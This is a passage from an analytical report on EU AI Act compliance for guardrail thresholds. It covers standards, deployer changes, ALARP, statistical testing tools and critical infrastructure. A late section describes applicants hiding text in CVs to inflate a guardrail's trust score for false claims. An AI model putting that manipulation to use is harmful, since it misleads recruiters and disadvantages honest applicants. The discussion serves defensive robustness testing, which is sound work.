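Many providers will buy their guardrail from another company. Article 25 then requires a written agreement covering the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. A provider that knows only its supplier's recommended threshold of 0.8 can hardly explain why 0.8 suits recruitment, so it should ask for calibration results and error rates on comparable data. Suppliers of most tools released under free and open-source licences do not have to sign such an agreement, so a provider using such a tool would have to produce the evidence itself.

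### Where the standards stand at the end of 2026

A provider could use harmonised standards to justify its thresholds if those standards addressed the topic. When the European Commission requested the standards, it said that following them would give a presumption of conformity with Articles 9 to 15, to the extent that the standards cover those articles. So far only the quality management standard has completed the process.

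| Standard | Subject | Status | Numbers for thresholds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | In the Official Journal since October 2026 | Describes procedures, with no sign of threshold values |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Draft, sent out for comment in May 2026 | Requires criteria but sets no acceptable levels |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Draft, sent out for comment in May 2026 | None known |
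| prEN 18229-4 | Accuracy | Registered as a project in August 2026 | Undecided |
| prEN 18229-5 | Robustness | Registered as a project in August 2026 | Undecided |

According to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation, CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026, and the Official Journal published the reference to it on 14 October. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes a framework for governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle. The standard changes little for thresholds, although the publication claims that it "changes everything". EN 18286 mainly supports Article 17, so a company that follows it can show that it has an orderly procedure for choosing a pass mark, but that procedure can still produce a bad pass mark.

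CEN-CENELEC's draft *AI Risk Management* (2026) comes closest to addressing threshold values. It requires providers to establish objective criteria for acceptable risk, but it "does not specify acceptable risk levels". It contains one process for setting and updating the criteria for individual risks and another for the overall risk. Its annexes cover interferences with fundamental rights and the objective evidence behind the criteria. Providers must also write a test plan and keep it in a risk management file.

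The draft takes its definition of that file from ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, which also lets the manufacturer decide what level of risk is acceptable. Manufacturers have worked this way for years, so the method is practical. But a notified body examines the riskier medical devices before sale, and hiring software doesn't require an outside examination, so the same freedom to set criteria is harder to defend in the AI standard.

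The draft also defines the state of the art as accepted good practice, which need not include research that is still experimental. If the final version keeps this definition, a provider probably could not be faulted for ignoring the newest ways of setting thresholds. A provider that had never measured its guardrail's errors would be harder to excuse.

Standards for accuracy and robustness are further behind. *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards portal, Portail Qualité, lists three parts of the "trustworthiness framework" as of July 2026, on logging, transparency and human oversight. *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page from the German standards institute DIN, gives 4 August 2026 as the start date for a separate part on accuracy, and DIN gives the same date for robustness. An earlier version of Part 2 seems to have covered both subjects, because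 DIN still lists that part under the title "Accuracy and robustness", though its summary is about transparency.

The accuracy standard will contain requirements as well as guidance, according to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, but it is not specific to any sector. It is therefore more likely to specify how providers should measure accuracy and report uncertainty than to set one minimum accuracy level for every high-risk use.

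To speed up standards development, CEN and CENELEC are temporarily letting a draft skip the final vote if it gets a positive result in the comment stage (*Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). The committee then deals with the comments in the next version of the standard, so someone who objects that a draft lacks minimum values might have to wait for a second edition. The European Commission could still object, because it reviews the substance of each standard before citing it in the Official Journal, according to its *General FAQ*.

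How the committees reach these decisions is in dispute. On 27 November 2026, the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more openness, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). If the standards leave the values to providers, the public has a strong interest in knowing who argued for that and why.

Commission guidelines do not fill the gap yet. The May 2026 draft guidelines cover only classification. In *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*, Bollard, King and colleagues (2026) expected guidance on compliance to follow, but no guidance on how to meet Articles 9 to 15 seems to have appeared by early December. For now, a provider preparing for December 2027 has to defend its thresholds with its own evidence.

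### After the system goes on sale

Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, following a plan in the technical documentation. Deployers supply some of this data. Article 26 requires them to monitor the system based on the instructions for use and, where relevant, inform the provider.

User complaints reveal more of a guardrail's false alarms than its misses. When the CV assistant withholds a good answer, the recruiter opens the CV, finds the information and complains. But the recruiter usually believes an unsupported answer that gets through, and an applicant who loses an interview because of it never learns why. A provider that relied on complaints would therefore tend to loosen the threshold. Estimating the misses requires checking a random sample of released answers against the CVs.

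The sample doesn't have to be very large. At a threshold of 0.8, the assistant in the example releases 7,230 answers a month, of which 30 are unsupported. A random check of 500 released answers would find about two unsupported ones, compared with about seven at a threshold of 0.6. One month's check could easily miss the difference by chance, but several months of checks would probably reveal it.

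Article 20 requires the provider to correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system immediately if the provider has reason to think that it no longer complies. Tightening the threshold could be enough to correct the system if it brings the misses back below the pass mark without creating a new problem.

Some failures also count as serious incidents, which the provider has to report to the authorities under Article 73. The definition includes deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. One wrong answer about an applicant's experience would rarely qualify. If the guardrail systematically withheld evidence that applicants of one ethnic origin were qualified, and they lost interviews as a result, the case for reporting would be much stronger.

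The provider must report an incident as soon as it has established a link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and normally within 15 days of learning of the incident. Shorter limits apply to deaths and some other cases. Article 73 also bars the provider from altering the system during its investigation in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, unless it informs the authorities first. An engineer who moves the threshold from 0.6 to 0.8 after an incident and reruns the cases without first informing the authorities could therefore break the law. It is safer to preserve the old configuration and the logs, and to tell the authorities before changing anything.

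### When a deployer loosens the threshold

Suppose the software company ships the CV assistant with a threshold of 0.8, and an employer's recruiters complain about the 1,800 supported answers it withholds each month. The employer lowers the threshold to 0.6. According to the table of error rates, this releases 1,170 more supported answers a month and 90 more unsupported ones. If a recruiter needs three minutes to look up a withheld answer, the employer saves about 58 hours of work a month, or 39 minutes for each additional unsupported answer.

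Whether the employer may do this depends first on the instructions for use, which Article 26 requires it to follow. If the instructions allow settings between 0.6 and 0.9 and state the error rates, the employer is using the assistant as intended. If they prescribe 0.8, doing this breaches the employer's duty as a deployer even if nothing goes wrong.

The change could also require a new conformity assessment under Article 43(4) if it is a substantial modification. Under Article 3(23), a change made after the system goes on sale is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment and it affects compliance with the high-risk requirements. A change to the intended purpose can also count. datalawgy notes in *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* that a deployer that makes a substantial modification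 can take on the provider's obligations.

In the example, the software company tested the assistant only at a threshold of 0.8 and set a 5% limit on unsupported answers that get through. At 0.6, the rate is 12%. This exceeds the limit that the conformity assessment relied on, and nobody has shown that 12% is acceptable. By lowering the threshold, the employer has probably made a substantial modification. It would then have to set up a quality management system, prepare technical documentation, carry out a conformity assessment and register the assistant, much as if it had developed the product.

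The employer could argue that it only used a setting the software company had provided. That argument is good if the company assessed the setting's full range but weak if it only built the slider, because Article 3(23) refers to changes foreseen or planned "in the initial conformity assessment". The company would still share some of the blame, because Article 9 requires it to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, and recruiters tired of false alarms will predictably look for a way to reduce them.

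| Change | Is it a substantial modification? |
|---|---|
| The employer moves from 0.8 to 0.7, within a range that the provider assessed and documented | No |
| The employer moves to 0.6, outside that range, and misses exceed the pass mark | Probably, and the employer becomes the provider |
| The employer moves to 0.9, also outside the range | Possibly, for example if the guardrail now withholds far more answers about one group |
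| The provider lowers the default for all customers | Yes, if it did not plan the change and compliance suffers |
| The provider installs a new guardrail model and keeps 0.8 | Possibly, because the same items may get different scores |

The threshold's value is a poor guide to whether a change is substantial. A new guardrail model could let through more unsupported answers at the same threshold, and a rule that required reassessment only when the threshold changed would not cover this.

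An assistant that is exempt because it was on sale before December 2027 could still come under the rules if its guardrail's behaviour changes enough. A significant design change ends the exemption, and recital 177 of the 2024 Act treats such a change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification.

The simplest solution is for the software company to measure both error rates at several settings before sale, such as 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and limit the slider to those that pass. In this example 0.6 would fail, so the employer could not select it. If 0.7 let through 4.5% of unsupported answers in the long run, it would meet the 5% limit but usually fail a test with 1,000 unsupported answers, because the test would find about 45 misses and the maximum is 38. The company would have to use a larger test to show that 0.7 is good enough, or improve the guardrail so that recruiters get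 fewer false alarms at 0.8.

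## How low must the remaining risk be, and how could that be shown?

The AI Act does not say how low the residual risk of a high-risk system must be. The provider usually has to judge that, and legal scholars disagree about whether it may consider the cost of further safeguards. Once someone has set a limit, tests can show whether a system meets it, but stricter limits require far more tests. It takes about 3,000 independent tests without a failure to support a limit of 1 in 1,000, and about three billion to support a limit of 1 in a billion.

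### When may a provider stop adding safeguards?

A provider can almost always add one more safeguard. The company behind the CV assistant could put a second guardrail after the first, and then a third. Each would catch a few more unsupported answers, but it would also cost money, slow the assistant down and withhold some good answers, so the company needs a rule for when to stop adding guardrails.

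Safety engineers often use a rule called ALARP, short for "as low as reasonably practicable". It sorts risks into three bands. Nobody may run an intolerable risk, whatever its benefits, and a broadly acceptable risk needs little further work. Anyone who runs a risk between these two has to keep reducing it until the next reduction would take money or effort grossly out of proportion to its benefit.

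*Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) maps the Act's categories onto the three bands of ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"). Prohibited practices form the intolerable band, high-risk systems the middle one, and the remaining systems the lowest. The match is loose, because ALARP's bands depend on how large a risk is, while a system enters Annex III because of what it is for. The paper also cites the transparency duties as Article 52, their number in the draft Act, so the details need checking against the final text. But this reading gives providers of high-risk systems a rule for when they can stop reducing risk, which Article 9 lacks.

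Suppose an extra check on answers about foreign qualifications would cost €30,000 a year and save five applicants from wrongly losing an interview. If the company values each lost interview at €2,000, the benefit is worth €10,000. The check would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but under ALARP the company would have to add it unless a cost of three times the benefit counts as grossly disproportionate.

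The same reasoning changes the operating threshold. Let g be the factor by which costs may exceed benefits before the disproportion is gross. The cost rule then tells the guardrail to block an answer when its probability of error p satisfies

p > C_block / (C_block + g × C_miss)

If a wrong answer is four times as bad as withholding a right one, the ordinary rule (g = 1) gives a minimum trust score of 0.8. With g = 3 the minimum rises to about 0.92, and with g = 10 to about 0.98. ALARP has no single agreed value of g, and some risk managers use a larger g for larger risks.

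### Does the Act let providers count costs?

The Commission's original 2021 proposal required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible" through design, with no mention of cost. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, called this unworkable, citing the example of medical devices. In 2010 the Commission objected to a risk management standard that equated "as far as possible" with "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Manufacturers then had to reduce every risk without considering economics. The organisations that certify devices complained that they no longer knew where risk reduction should end, and some consultants advised manufacturers to keep their economic analysis in a separate document.

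Fraser and Bello y Villarino preferred a standard of reasonableness, which courts already apply in negligence cases. Common-law courts weigh four factors: how likely the harm is, how severe it would be, what a precaution costs, and how much the precaution reduces the usefulness of the activity. The last factor explains why speed limits are not set at five kilometres an hour. For the CV assistant, a minimum trust score of 0.99 might stop nearly every unsupported answer but also make the assistant hardly ever answer recruiters.

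The European Parliament proposed amendments along these lines in 2023, but lawmakers accepted only part of them, as the current text on the European Commission's *Article 9* page shows.

| Point in Article 9 | Commission, 2021 | Parliament, 2023 | Current text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reducing risk through design | "As far as possible" | "As far as technically feasible" | "As far as technically feasible" |
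| Remaining risk | Judged acceptable | "Reasonably" judged acceptable | Judged acceptable |
| Outside experts and stakeholders | Not mentioned | Involved when relevant | Not mentioned |
| Weighing safeguards against the system's benefits | Not mentioned | Included | Not mentioned |

Both sides can find support here. "Technically feasible" does not include cost, and the lawmakers passed over the Parliament's wording on benefits. Ebers (2025), in *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, counts the lack of a risk-benefit analysis among the Act's problems. On the other hand, Article 9 asks for "appropriate and targeted" measures, and Article 9(3) covers only risks that a provider can "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate through design, development or technical information. (Read literally, Article 9(3) would exclude a grave risk that nobody can reasonably reduce, which can hardly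 be what the lawmakers wanted.)

ALARP looks like a fair compromise, because it lets a provider stop reducing risk at some point but gives safety much more weight than cost. A court could still reject it. A provider that relies on it should put its cost calculations in the risk management file, where an authority can question them, rather than in the separate document that the medical device consultants recommended.

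### Who should make the judgement?

Article 9(5) requires the residual risk to be judged acceptable but does not specify who decides. Most providers of Annex III systems assess their own systems, so they make this judgement themselves. Fraser and Bello y Villarino regard this as a strong objection to a reasonableness standard, because a company has an interest in settling every doubt in favour of lower costs. They do not think technical standards solve the problem either, because standards committees consist largely of industry insiders with little experience of human rights. They would prefer guidance from a regulator with political legitimacy, and a say for the people affected.

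StandICT.eu describes defining the acceptable residual risk as a key task in risk management, but the draft standard on risk management leaves this task to the provider.

*Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* (Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2023) makes the more basic objection that the Commission promised trustworthy AI, but its proposal conflated trustworthiness with acceptable risk. Experts, mostly the developers, judge acceptability before a system is sold, whereas trustworthiness has to be established and maintained over time through repeated controls, communication and accountability. People who have historically faced discrimination may also have good reason to distrust signals that satisfy everyone else.

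The objection concerned the 2021 proposal and public bodies, whose services citizens often cannot avoid. Job applicants similarly rarely get to choose whether an employer uses AI. The current Act meets part of the objection by requiring risk management to continue throughout a system's life, but Article 9 still gives applicants no part in deciding which risks to them are acceptable.

The term "trust score" can cause the same confusion. A calibrated score of 0.95 is evidence that an answer is reliable, but whether an applicant should trust the employer and the software company also depends on who chose the threshold, what they counted as harm, and what they do when the assistant makes a mistake about someone.

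### Which event should the provider count?

Anyone who sets a limit has to say what it is a limit on. In the earlier example, the CV assistant released 7,230 answers a month at a threshold of 0.8, of which 30 were unsupported. Those figures give very different probabilities for different events:

| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| A given released answer is unsupported | 0.4% |
| At least one of five released answers about an applicant is unsupported | 2% |
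| At least one unsupported answer reaches a recruiter during the year | Practically 100% |

The middle row assumes that errors are independent. Over a year, recruiters would receive about 360 unsupported answers. If one in 50 of those answers led to someone losing an interview, about seven people would lose one.

Gasiola and colleagues use social media to show how this choice can hide a risk. A single post may affect a user's mental health only slightly, and harmful posts may be rare among those the user sees, but the effects add up.

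The yearly number of people harmed seems a better measure of residual risk than the rate of harm per answer, because only the yearly number grows with the number of applicants. The rate is much easier to test, so a provider could test it and multiply it by the expected number of answers per year, as long as it publishes both figures and updates the second when sales grow.

### How bad is each harm, and how do the harms add up?

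Severity is harder to measure than probability. Economists often convert harms to money, and courts sometimes do so for violations of rights. Gasiola and colleagues mention a case in which an EU court awarded €400 to someone whose personal data the Commission had unlawfully transferred abroad. But in its impact assessment for the AI Act, the Commission accepted that the effect on fundamental rights could not be quantified, at least not in money.

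Gasiola and colleagues suggest ranking harms instead, for example as low, medium, high or very high. Ranking doesn't require a common unit, but it doesn't show how many minor harms are as bad as one serious harm. A provider needs that number to calculate expected risk, which is the sum of each harm's probability times its severity.

For events that happen many times a year, the expected number of cases can replace the probability. The table shows the expected risk of three invented hazards of the CV assistant. One version scores the four ranks 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the other 1, 10, 100 and 1,000.

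| Hazard | Cases a year | Severity | Expected risk, scale 1 to 4 | Expected risk, scale 1 to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiter gets a trivial fact wrong | 300 | Low | 300 | 300 |
| Applicant wrongly loses an interview | 10 | High | 30 | 1,000 |
| Health details of all applicants leak | 0.01 | Very high | 0.04 | 10 |

On the first scale, trivial errors look ten times as important as lost interviews, while on the second, lost interviews are more than three times as important as trivial errors. The ranking of the harms and the evidence about how often they occur are the same in both cases.

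The leak ranks last on both scales because it is so unlikely, even though it would be the worst of the three hazards if it happened. A provider that looked only at the total would spend its whole budget on the other two. It could avoid this by setting a separate limit for very severe harms before adding up the risks, which is close to the severity-first approach that Gasiola and colleagues find in the Act's risk categories. They would also weigh the system's benefits and the costs of regulation, so on their view a low total isn't enough to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

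### Risk hacking

All these choices let a provider pick the method that produces the lowest risk figure. Gasiola and colleagues call this "risk hacking". A provider can do it without false data by measuring risk per answer instead of over a year of use, choosing a scale on which serious harms score little more than minor ones, or using the lower end of a range of estimates.

Their most striking example is a provider that gains by testing less. Suppose the software company checks 20 released answers and finds that all of them are supported. It could honestly report three different figures for the rate of unsupported answers:

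- 0%, the share of failures observed
- 4.5%, an estimate that treats every failure rate as equally likely before the test, (0 + 1)/(20 + 2)
- 14%, the highest rate that the test can't rule out with 95% confidence

If the company is allowed to report the first figure, it has a reason to stop after 20 answers, because a larger test might find a failure. The third figure gives it a reason to test more, because the upper bound falls from 14% after 20 tests to 0.1% after 3,000 if all the answers are supported.

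Gasiola and colleagues recommend requiring estimates under several interpretations. This would make selective reporting harder, but someone would still have to decide what to do when the estimates disagree. It would help more if the provider also had to define the event, severity scale and confidence level before testing, as Article 9(8) already requires for metrics and thresholds.

### Setting the limit apart from the test

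Levy and Perl, in *Bounding the Black Box*, would take the choice away from the provider. Their procedure has two stages:

1. A public authority sets the highest acceptable failure probability, called δ, and the range of input variations in which the system has to work, called ε. It publishes both.
2. The developer runs a statistical test that gives an upper bound on the true failure rate. The system passes only if this bound is no higher than δ.

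For the CV assistant, δ might be 0.1%, and ε might cover typing errors, unusual layouts and different ways of writing dates. The authority would choose 0.1% much as a government chooses a speed limit, by deciding how much harm people should accept in return for the benefits. Testing the assistant against that limit would then be an engineering task. The test needs no access to the inside of the model, so an independent body could repeat it.

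This separation would prevent most of the risk hacking described above, but nobody in the EU has the job of carrying out the first stage. Levy and Perl say that developers should not set their own limits, yet under the current Act they do. A company could partly separate the stages by having its board set δ and ε before the engineers see any results, though the board has the same commercial interests as the engineers.

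### How many tests does a limit need?

The simplest test is to count failures. Suppose the true failure rate is p and the tests are independent. The probability of seeing no failure in n tests is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that is still compatible with such a result, at 95% confidence, is the one for which this probability is 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 tests without a failure, the bound is therefore about 0.1%. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

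A system can easily fail this test even though it meets the limit. If the true failure rate is 0.05%, half the limit, 3,000 tests will find at least one failure 78% of the time. The provider can decide in advance to allow some failures, but then it needs more tests:

| Failures allowed | Tests needed to show a rate below 0.1% (95% confidence) | Chance that a system with a true rate of 0.05% passes |
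|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 22% |
| 1 | 4,740 | 32% |
| 3 | 7,750 | 46% |
| 10 | 16,960 | 77% |

To test the CV assistant, a person compares a released answer with the CV. If each comparison takes three minutes, 3,000 tests take 150 hours and 16,960 take about 850. A software company could pay for this work, though perhaps not after every update.

Article 9(5) applies to each hazard as well as to the whole system, so one set of tests is rarely enough. To be 95% confident that all ten hazards in a system are within their limits, a provider needs about 99.5% confidence for each. That takes about 5,300 tests per hazard without a failure, or 53,000 in total.

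The tests also have to be independent. If the company writes 30 test CVs and makes 100 slightly different copies of each, it has 3,000 tests. But if the assistant handles all copies of a CV the same way, the company learns only about as much as it would from 30 tests, and the bound is close to 10%.

### Estimating rare failures without waiting for them

Levy and Perl do not rely on counting alone. They use a tool called RoMA, which estimates how often small random changes to an input would make a neural network give a wrong answer. It works roughly as follows:

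1. Take an input, such as a photograph of a pedestrian, and make many randomly altered copies within ε.
2. Run the network on each copy and record its highest confidence in any wrong answer.
3. Check whether these confidence values follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If they don't, try a mathematical transformation that brings them closer to one.
4. Use the curve to calculate how often the confidence in a wrong answer would exceed a set limit.

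Suppose the confidence values average 0.20, with a standard deviation of 0.05. A limit of 0.50 is then six standard deviations above the average. On a normal curve, values that high have a probability of about 1 in a billion, so RoMA could report this rate after testing perhaps 1,000 copies, none of which came close to failing.

This works only if the curve is accurate far beyond the data. Suppose that one alteration in 100,000 triggers a different kind of error. A sample of 1,000 copies has a 99% chance of containing none of these. RoMA could estimate a failure rate of 1 in a billion when the true rate is 10,000 times as high. Levy and Perl acknowledge that random sampling can miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness and so certify an unsafe system.

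RoMA's reported accuracy is good, but it was measured on failures much more common than the ones at issue here. On small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, with about 300 neurons each, its estimates differed by less than 1% from exact calculations. RoMA took under 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours. In a test of random typing errors in text, its two estimates of the share of harmless changes were 94.44% and 93.94%, compared with true values of 94.61% and 93.84%.

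An error of 0.17 percentage points hardly matters when about 6% of changes cause a failure, but it is 1.7 million times as large as a limit of 1 in a billion. These results therefore provide little evidence that RoMA can certify such a limit. Levy helped develop RoMA and carry out the comparison, so an independent test would be valuable.

Text raises a further problem, which matters for guardrails on language models. With typing errors, the confidence values often do not follow a normal distribution even after the transformation, so the formal guarantee no longer holds. One proposed remedy is to redefine ε until they do, for example by replacing words with similar ones instead of changing letters. Levy and Perl want the certificate to state which variations it leaves out. Even so, a certificate limited to synonyms would not cover the typing errors that recruiters and applicants make. Redefining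 ε would also come close to risk hacking if the provider chose the new range.

### From one input to a whole category

RoMA deals with variations of one input, and a second tool, gRoMA, extends it to a category such as "pedestrian detected". gRoMA draws a random sample of inputs from the category, runs RoMA on each one that the network classifies correctly, and averages the results. It then adds a margin of error to allow for the inputs it did not draw.

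The calculation includes only correctly classified inputs. If a camera system misses 2% of pedestrians in clear photographs, those photographs are excluded. The system could therefore get an excellent score for coping with glare and noise and still miss one pedestrian in 50. An ordinary accuracy test would have to accompany the certificate.

The margin of error comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which works for an average of any independent values between 0 and 1. To keep the margin below t with a probability of error α, the sample size has to be

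n = ln(1/α) / (2t²)

Because t is squared, a margin ten times as small takes 100 times as many samples. Levy and Perl note that a developer can use the inequality to calculate the sample size for a limit of 10⁻⁹ (1 in a billion) at 99% confidence, but they do not state the result. With a margin of 10⁻⁹, the test needs about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ samples, which would take about 73 million years at 1,000 samples a second. Each sample in gRoMA is an image that needs its own set of altered copies.

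The table compares this with counting. In each row, the counting test finds no failures and the Hoeffding margin equals the limit.

| Limit | Counting, 95% confidence | Counting, 99% confidence | Hoeffding, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 460 | 23,000 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,600 | 2.3 million |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 4.6 million | 2.3 × 10¹² |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 4.6 billion | 2.3 × 10¹⁸ |

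Counting is less flexible than Hoeffding's inequality because each test has to end in a plain pass or fail, but at the lowest limit, 1 in a billion, it needs 500 million times fewer samples. Levy and Perl acknowledge that Hoeffding's inequality is very conservative and might lead developers to abandon systems that are safe enough. At the lowest limit, no developer could even finish the test that the inequality requires.

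### The braking example

Levy and Perl illustrate their procedure with a car's automatic emergency brake, which uses a neural network to recognise pedestrians. They borrow their limit from aviation, where a safety-critical function such as flight control may fail at most 10⁻⁹ times per hour. They then divide this limit between three kinds of disturbance: glare, scratches on the lens, and electronic noise from an ageing sensor. Each gets a weight ω for how often it occurs, and the weighted failure probabilities must not add up to more than the limit:

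Σ ω × P(failure | disturbance) ≤ δ

With invented figures, the division might look like this:

| Disturbance | Share of driving time (ω) | Permitted failure rate | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 100% | 0.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Glare | 2% | 15 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.3 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Scratches | 0.5% | 40 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Total | | | 1.0 × 10⁻⁹ |

This method usefully turns a general limit into separate targets, and a provider could apply it to a guardrail that faces several kinds of difficult input. The weights also need evidence, because if glare affected 10% of driving time instead of 2%, its contribution alone would be 1.5 × 10⁻⁹, above the whole limit.

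The example is a proof of concept. It includes no image count, measured failure rate or result for a real car. Levy and Perl say that full validation would require certifying a system in actual use and repeating the test after software updates.

### A rate per hour is not a rate per image

The braking example also mixes two units. The limit is 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, but the test measures the probability that an altered image leads to a wrong classification. The system passes if that probability is at most 10⁻⁹.

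Suppose the camera takes 30 images a second, or 108,000 an hour. If each image had an independent failure probability of 10⁻⁹, there would be a failure about every 9,300 hours, which is 108,000 times the permitted rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour. To meet that limit, the failure probability per image would have to be about 9 × 10⁻¹⁵. Showing this by counting failures would take more than 300 trillion images without one.

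That calculation is too strict in one respect. A single misread image need not stop the car from braking, because another arrives a thirtieth of a second later, and most images show no pedestrian in danger. A more sensible conversion is

failures per hour = dangerous encounters per hour × probability of failure per encounter

If a car has to brake for a pedestrian once in 100 hours, a failure probability of 10⁻⁷ per encounter meets the hourly limit. But a test on separate images does not measure this probability, because images from one encounter share the same glare and scratches, so a network that misreads the first may well misread the next 20. Converting a per-image error rate into an hourly failure rate requires data on how often dangerous encounters occur and how strongly errors cluster within them.

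Testing the hourly rate directly is hardly easier, because it would take three billion hours of driving without a failure. A million cars that each drove for an hour a day would need about eight years, and a significant software update in that time would mean starting again. As Levy and Perl explain, aviation instead proves its software safe through traceable development, code review and analysis of how the program runs, and these methods do not work on a neural network's learned weights. A developer that adopts aviation's target failure rate without these methods therefore cannot show that it has met the target.

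Most guardrails do not need such a limit. A recruitment company that wants no more than 10 unsupported answers among 7,230 a month needs a failure rate of at most about 0.14%, and around 2,200 tests without a failure would support that.

### When the inputs change or someone attacks

Any such bound applies only to inputs like the ones in the test. Suppose the software company tests 3,000 released answers, finds no failures and reports a failure rate below 0.1%, but none of the test CVs was scanned. A new customer then receives scanned CVs. Answers about them make up 2% of released answers, and half of them are unsupported. The overall failure rate is now at least 1%, ten times the reported bound, although nobody has changed the assistant or its threshold.

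More tests on ordinary CVs would not have helped. After three million answers, the company would have reported a rate below 1 in a million and been wrong by a factor of 10,000. Levy and Perl state that a certificate becomes invalid if conditions move materially outside the tested range, and they propose a monitor that detects this and switches the system to a safe fallback. The CV assistant could similarly detect scans and refuse to answer questions about them. The monitor can also make mistakes, so the estimate of residual risk should include its miss rate.

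Deliberate attacks are a harder case, because an attacker does not choose inputs at random. Suppose one in a million ways of hiding text in a CV raises the trust score of a false claim. A random test with 3,000 samples would almost certainly find none of them. An applicant with a program that tries a million variations would have about a 63% chance of finding one, and could share it with other applicants, for whom it might work every time. RoMA excludes malicious inputs and treats failures as random faults, as aviation engineers do.

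Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist manipulation, so a provider needs a separate test in which people or programs search for failures. The provider could report how many attempts the attackers needed before their first success, what they knew about the guardrail, and whether the same trick worked again. A failure rate would be misleading because it would depend on how skilled the attackers were and how long they kept trying.

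## What would thresholds have to do in critical infrastructure?

In critical infrastructure, a guardrail threshold would have to limit both the dangerous commands that the guardrail lets through and the necessary commands that it blocks, because either can cause physical harm. The AI Act does not set an acceptable rate for either. IEC 61508, an older engineering standard, does tie its categories to failure rates, but a guardrail based on machine learning is hard to assign to one of those categories.

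### What counts as a safety component?

Point 2 of Annex III covers AI systems intended as safety components in running critical digital infrastructure, managing road traffic, or supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. Most AI in these sectors is not a safety component, so whether a system is high-risk under this point depends mainly on the definition of "safety component".

The 2026 amendment rewrote that definition because, according to the European Parliament and Council, the old one risked making too many systems high-risk. Under Article 3(14), a component of a product or of an AI system can now qualify in two ways:

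- Its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety, or to property.
- Its failure or malfunctioning endangers the health and safety of persons or property.

Article 6(1a) excludes systems that serve only non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control, but Article 6(1b) re-includes any system whose failure would endanger health and safety.

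The European Commission's draft guidelines, which predate the amendment, sort a number of examples:

| System | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure monitor for drinking water | Yes | It is a safety component in water distribution |
| Fire alarm controller in a cloud computing centre | Yes | It helps to prevent injury and damage to the building |
| Software that adjusts traffic lights to traffic | Yes | It limits physical harm on the road |
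| Forecaster of electricity demand | No | Other systems handle the core safety functions |
| Cybersecurity monitor for grid networks | No | It serves only cybersecurity |
| Maintenance predictor for gas pipelines | No | Existing safety systems work independently of it |

Some of the other examples are hard to reconcile. A tool that finds anomalies in grid data is high-risk if it supports decisions about critical functions such as grid stability or shutdown, but a tool that warns the control centre of an impending outage so that an operator can switch loads is not high-risk. A real-time translator for transport staff is high-risk, although the Commission excludes systems that are merely supportive or informational.

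A larger problem is that the European Commission accepts both ways of qualifying as a safety component for regulated products, but only the first for infrastructure. An infrastructure system has to perform a safety function that directly protects the infrastructure's physical integrity. Software that makes a household gas boiler more efficient is a safety component if its failure could cause an explosion or produce carbon monoxide. But software that forecasts grid imbalances is not, even though the Commission acknowledges that a malfunction could affect grid stability and disrupt the electricity supply.

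The final guidelines may have to include more systems than the draft does, because Article 6(1b) makes no exception for infrastructure. The Commission could point out that Annex III covers only systems "intended to be used" as safety components, and nobody intends a forecaster as one, but Article 6(1) uses the same words about products.

### Is the guardrail itself a safety component?

Suppose a software company sells an electricity network operator an assistant for controlling the grid. A language model issues commands, such as opening a circuit breaker, changing a transformer's voltage or disconnecting some customers. A second model, the guardrail, gives each command a risk score and blocks it if the score is above a threshold. Commands that pass take effect without a person checking them.

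There is a strong case that this guardrail is a safety component. Article 3(14) expressly includes components of an AI system, and the guardrail's purpose is to prevent physical harm. The Commission's list of safety functions in infrastructure includes preventing operations from starting when a system detects abnormal behaviour, which is close to what the guardrail does. The guardrail's failure could also endanger people. In the draft on regulated products, the Commission treats false positives, false negatives and delays as failures, and preventing a protective response as endangerment. On that reading, either missing a dangerous command or wrongly blocking an emergency command could count as a failure that endangers people.

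The operator or the software company could still argue that the guardrail is not a safety component, depending on how they had built the system:

- A filter that only detects hackers' instructions serves cybersecurity, which recital 55 excludes.
- If a conventional protection system would prevent the harm anyway, the Commission wants authorities to take that backup into account.
- A fixed rule, such as "never exceed 110% of rated load", is probably not an AI system at all.
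- If the assistant only made suggestions and an operator entered every command, the guardrail would resemble the warning tools that the Commission treats as lacking a direct safety function.

None of these arguments works for a learned guardrail that is the last barrier between the assistant and the grid. That guardrail is probably high-risk if the network operator is a critical entity, a condition discussed below. The Article 6(3) exemption is unlikely to apply. The Commission rules it out for the fire alarm controller because the controller helps prevent damage, and the same reasoning applies here.

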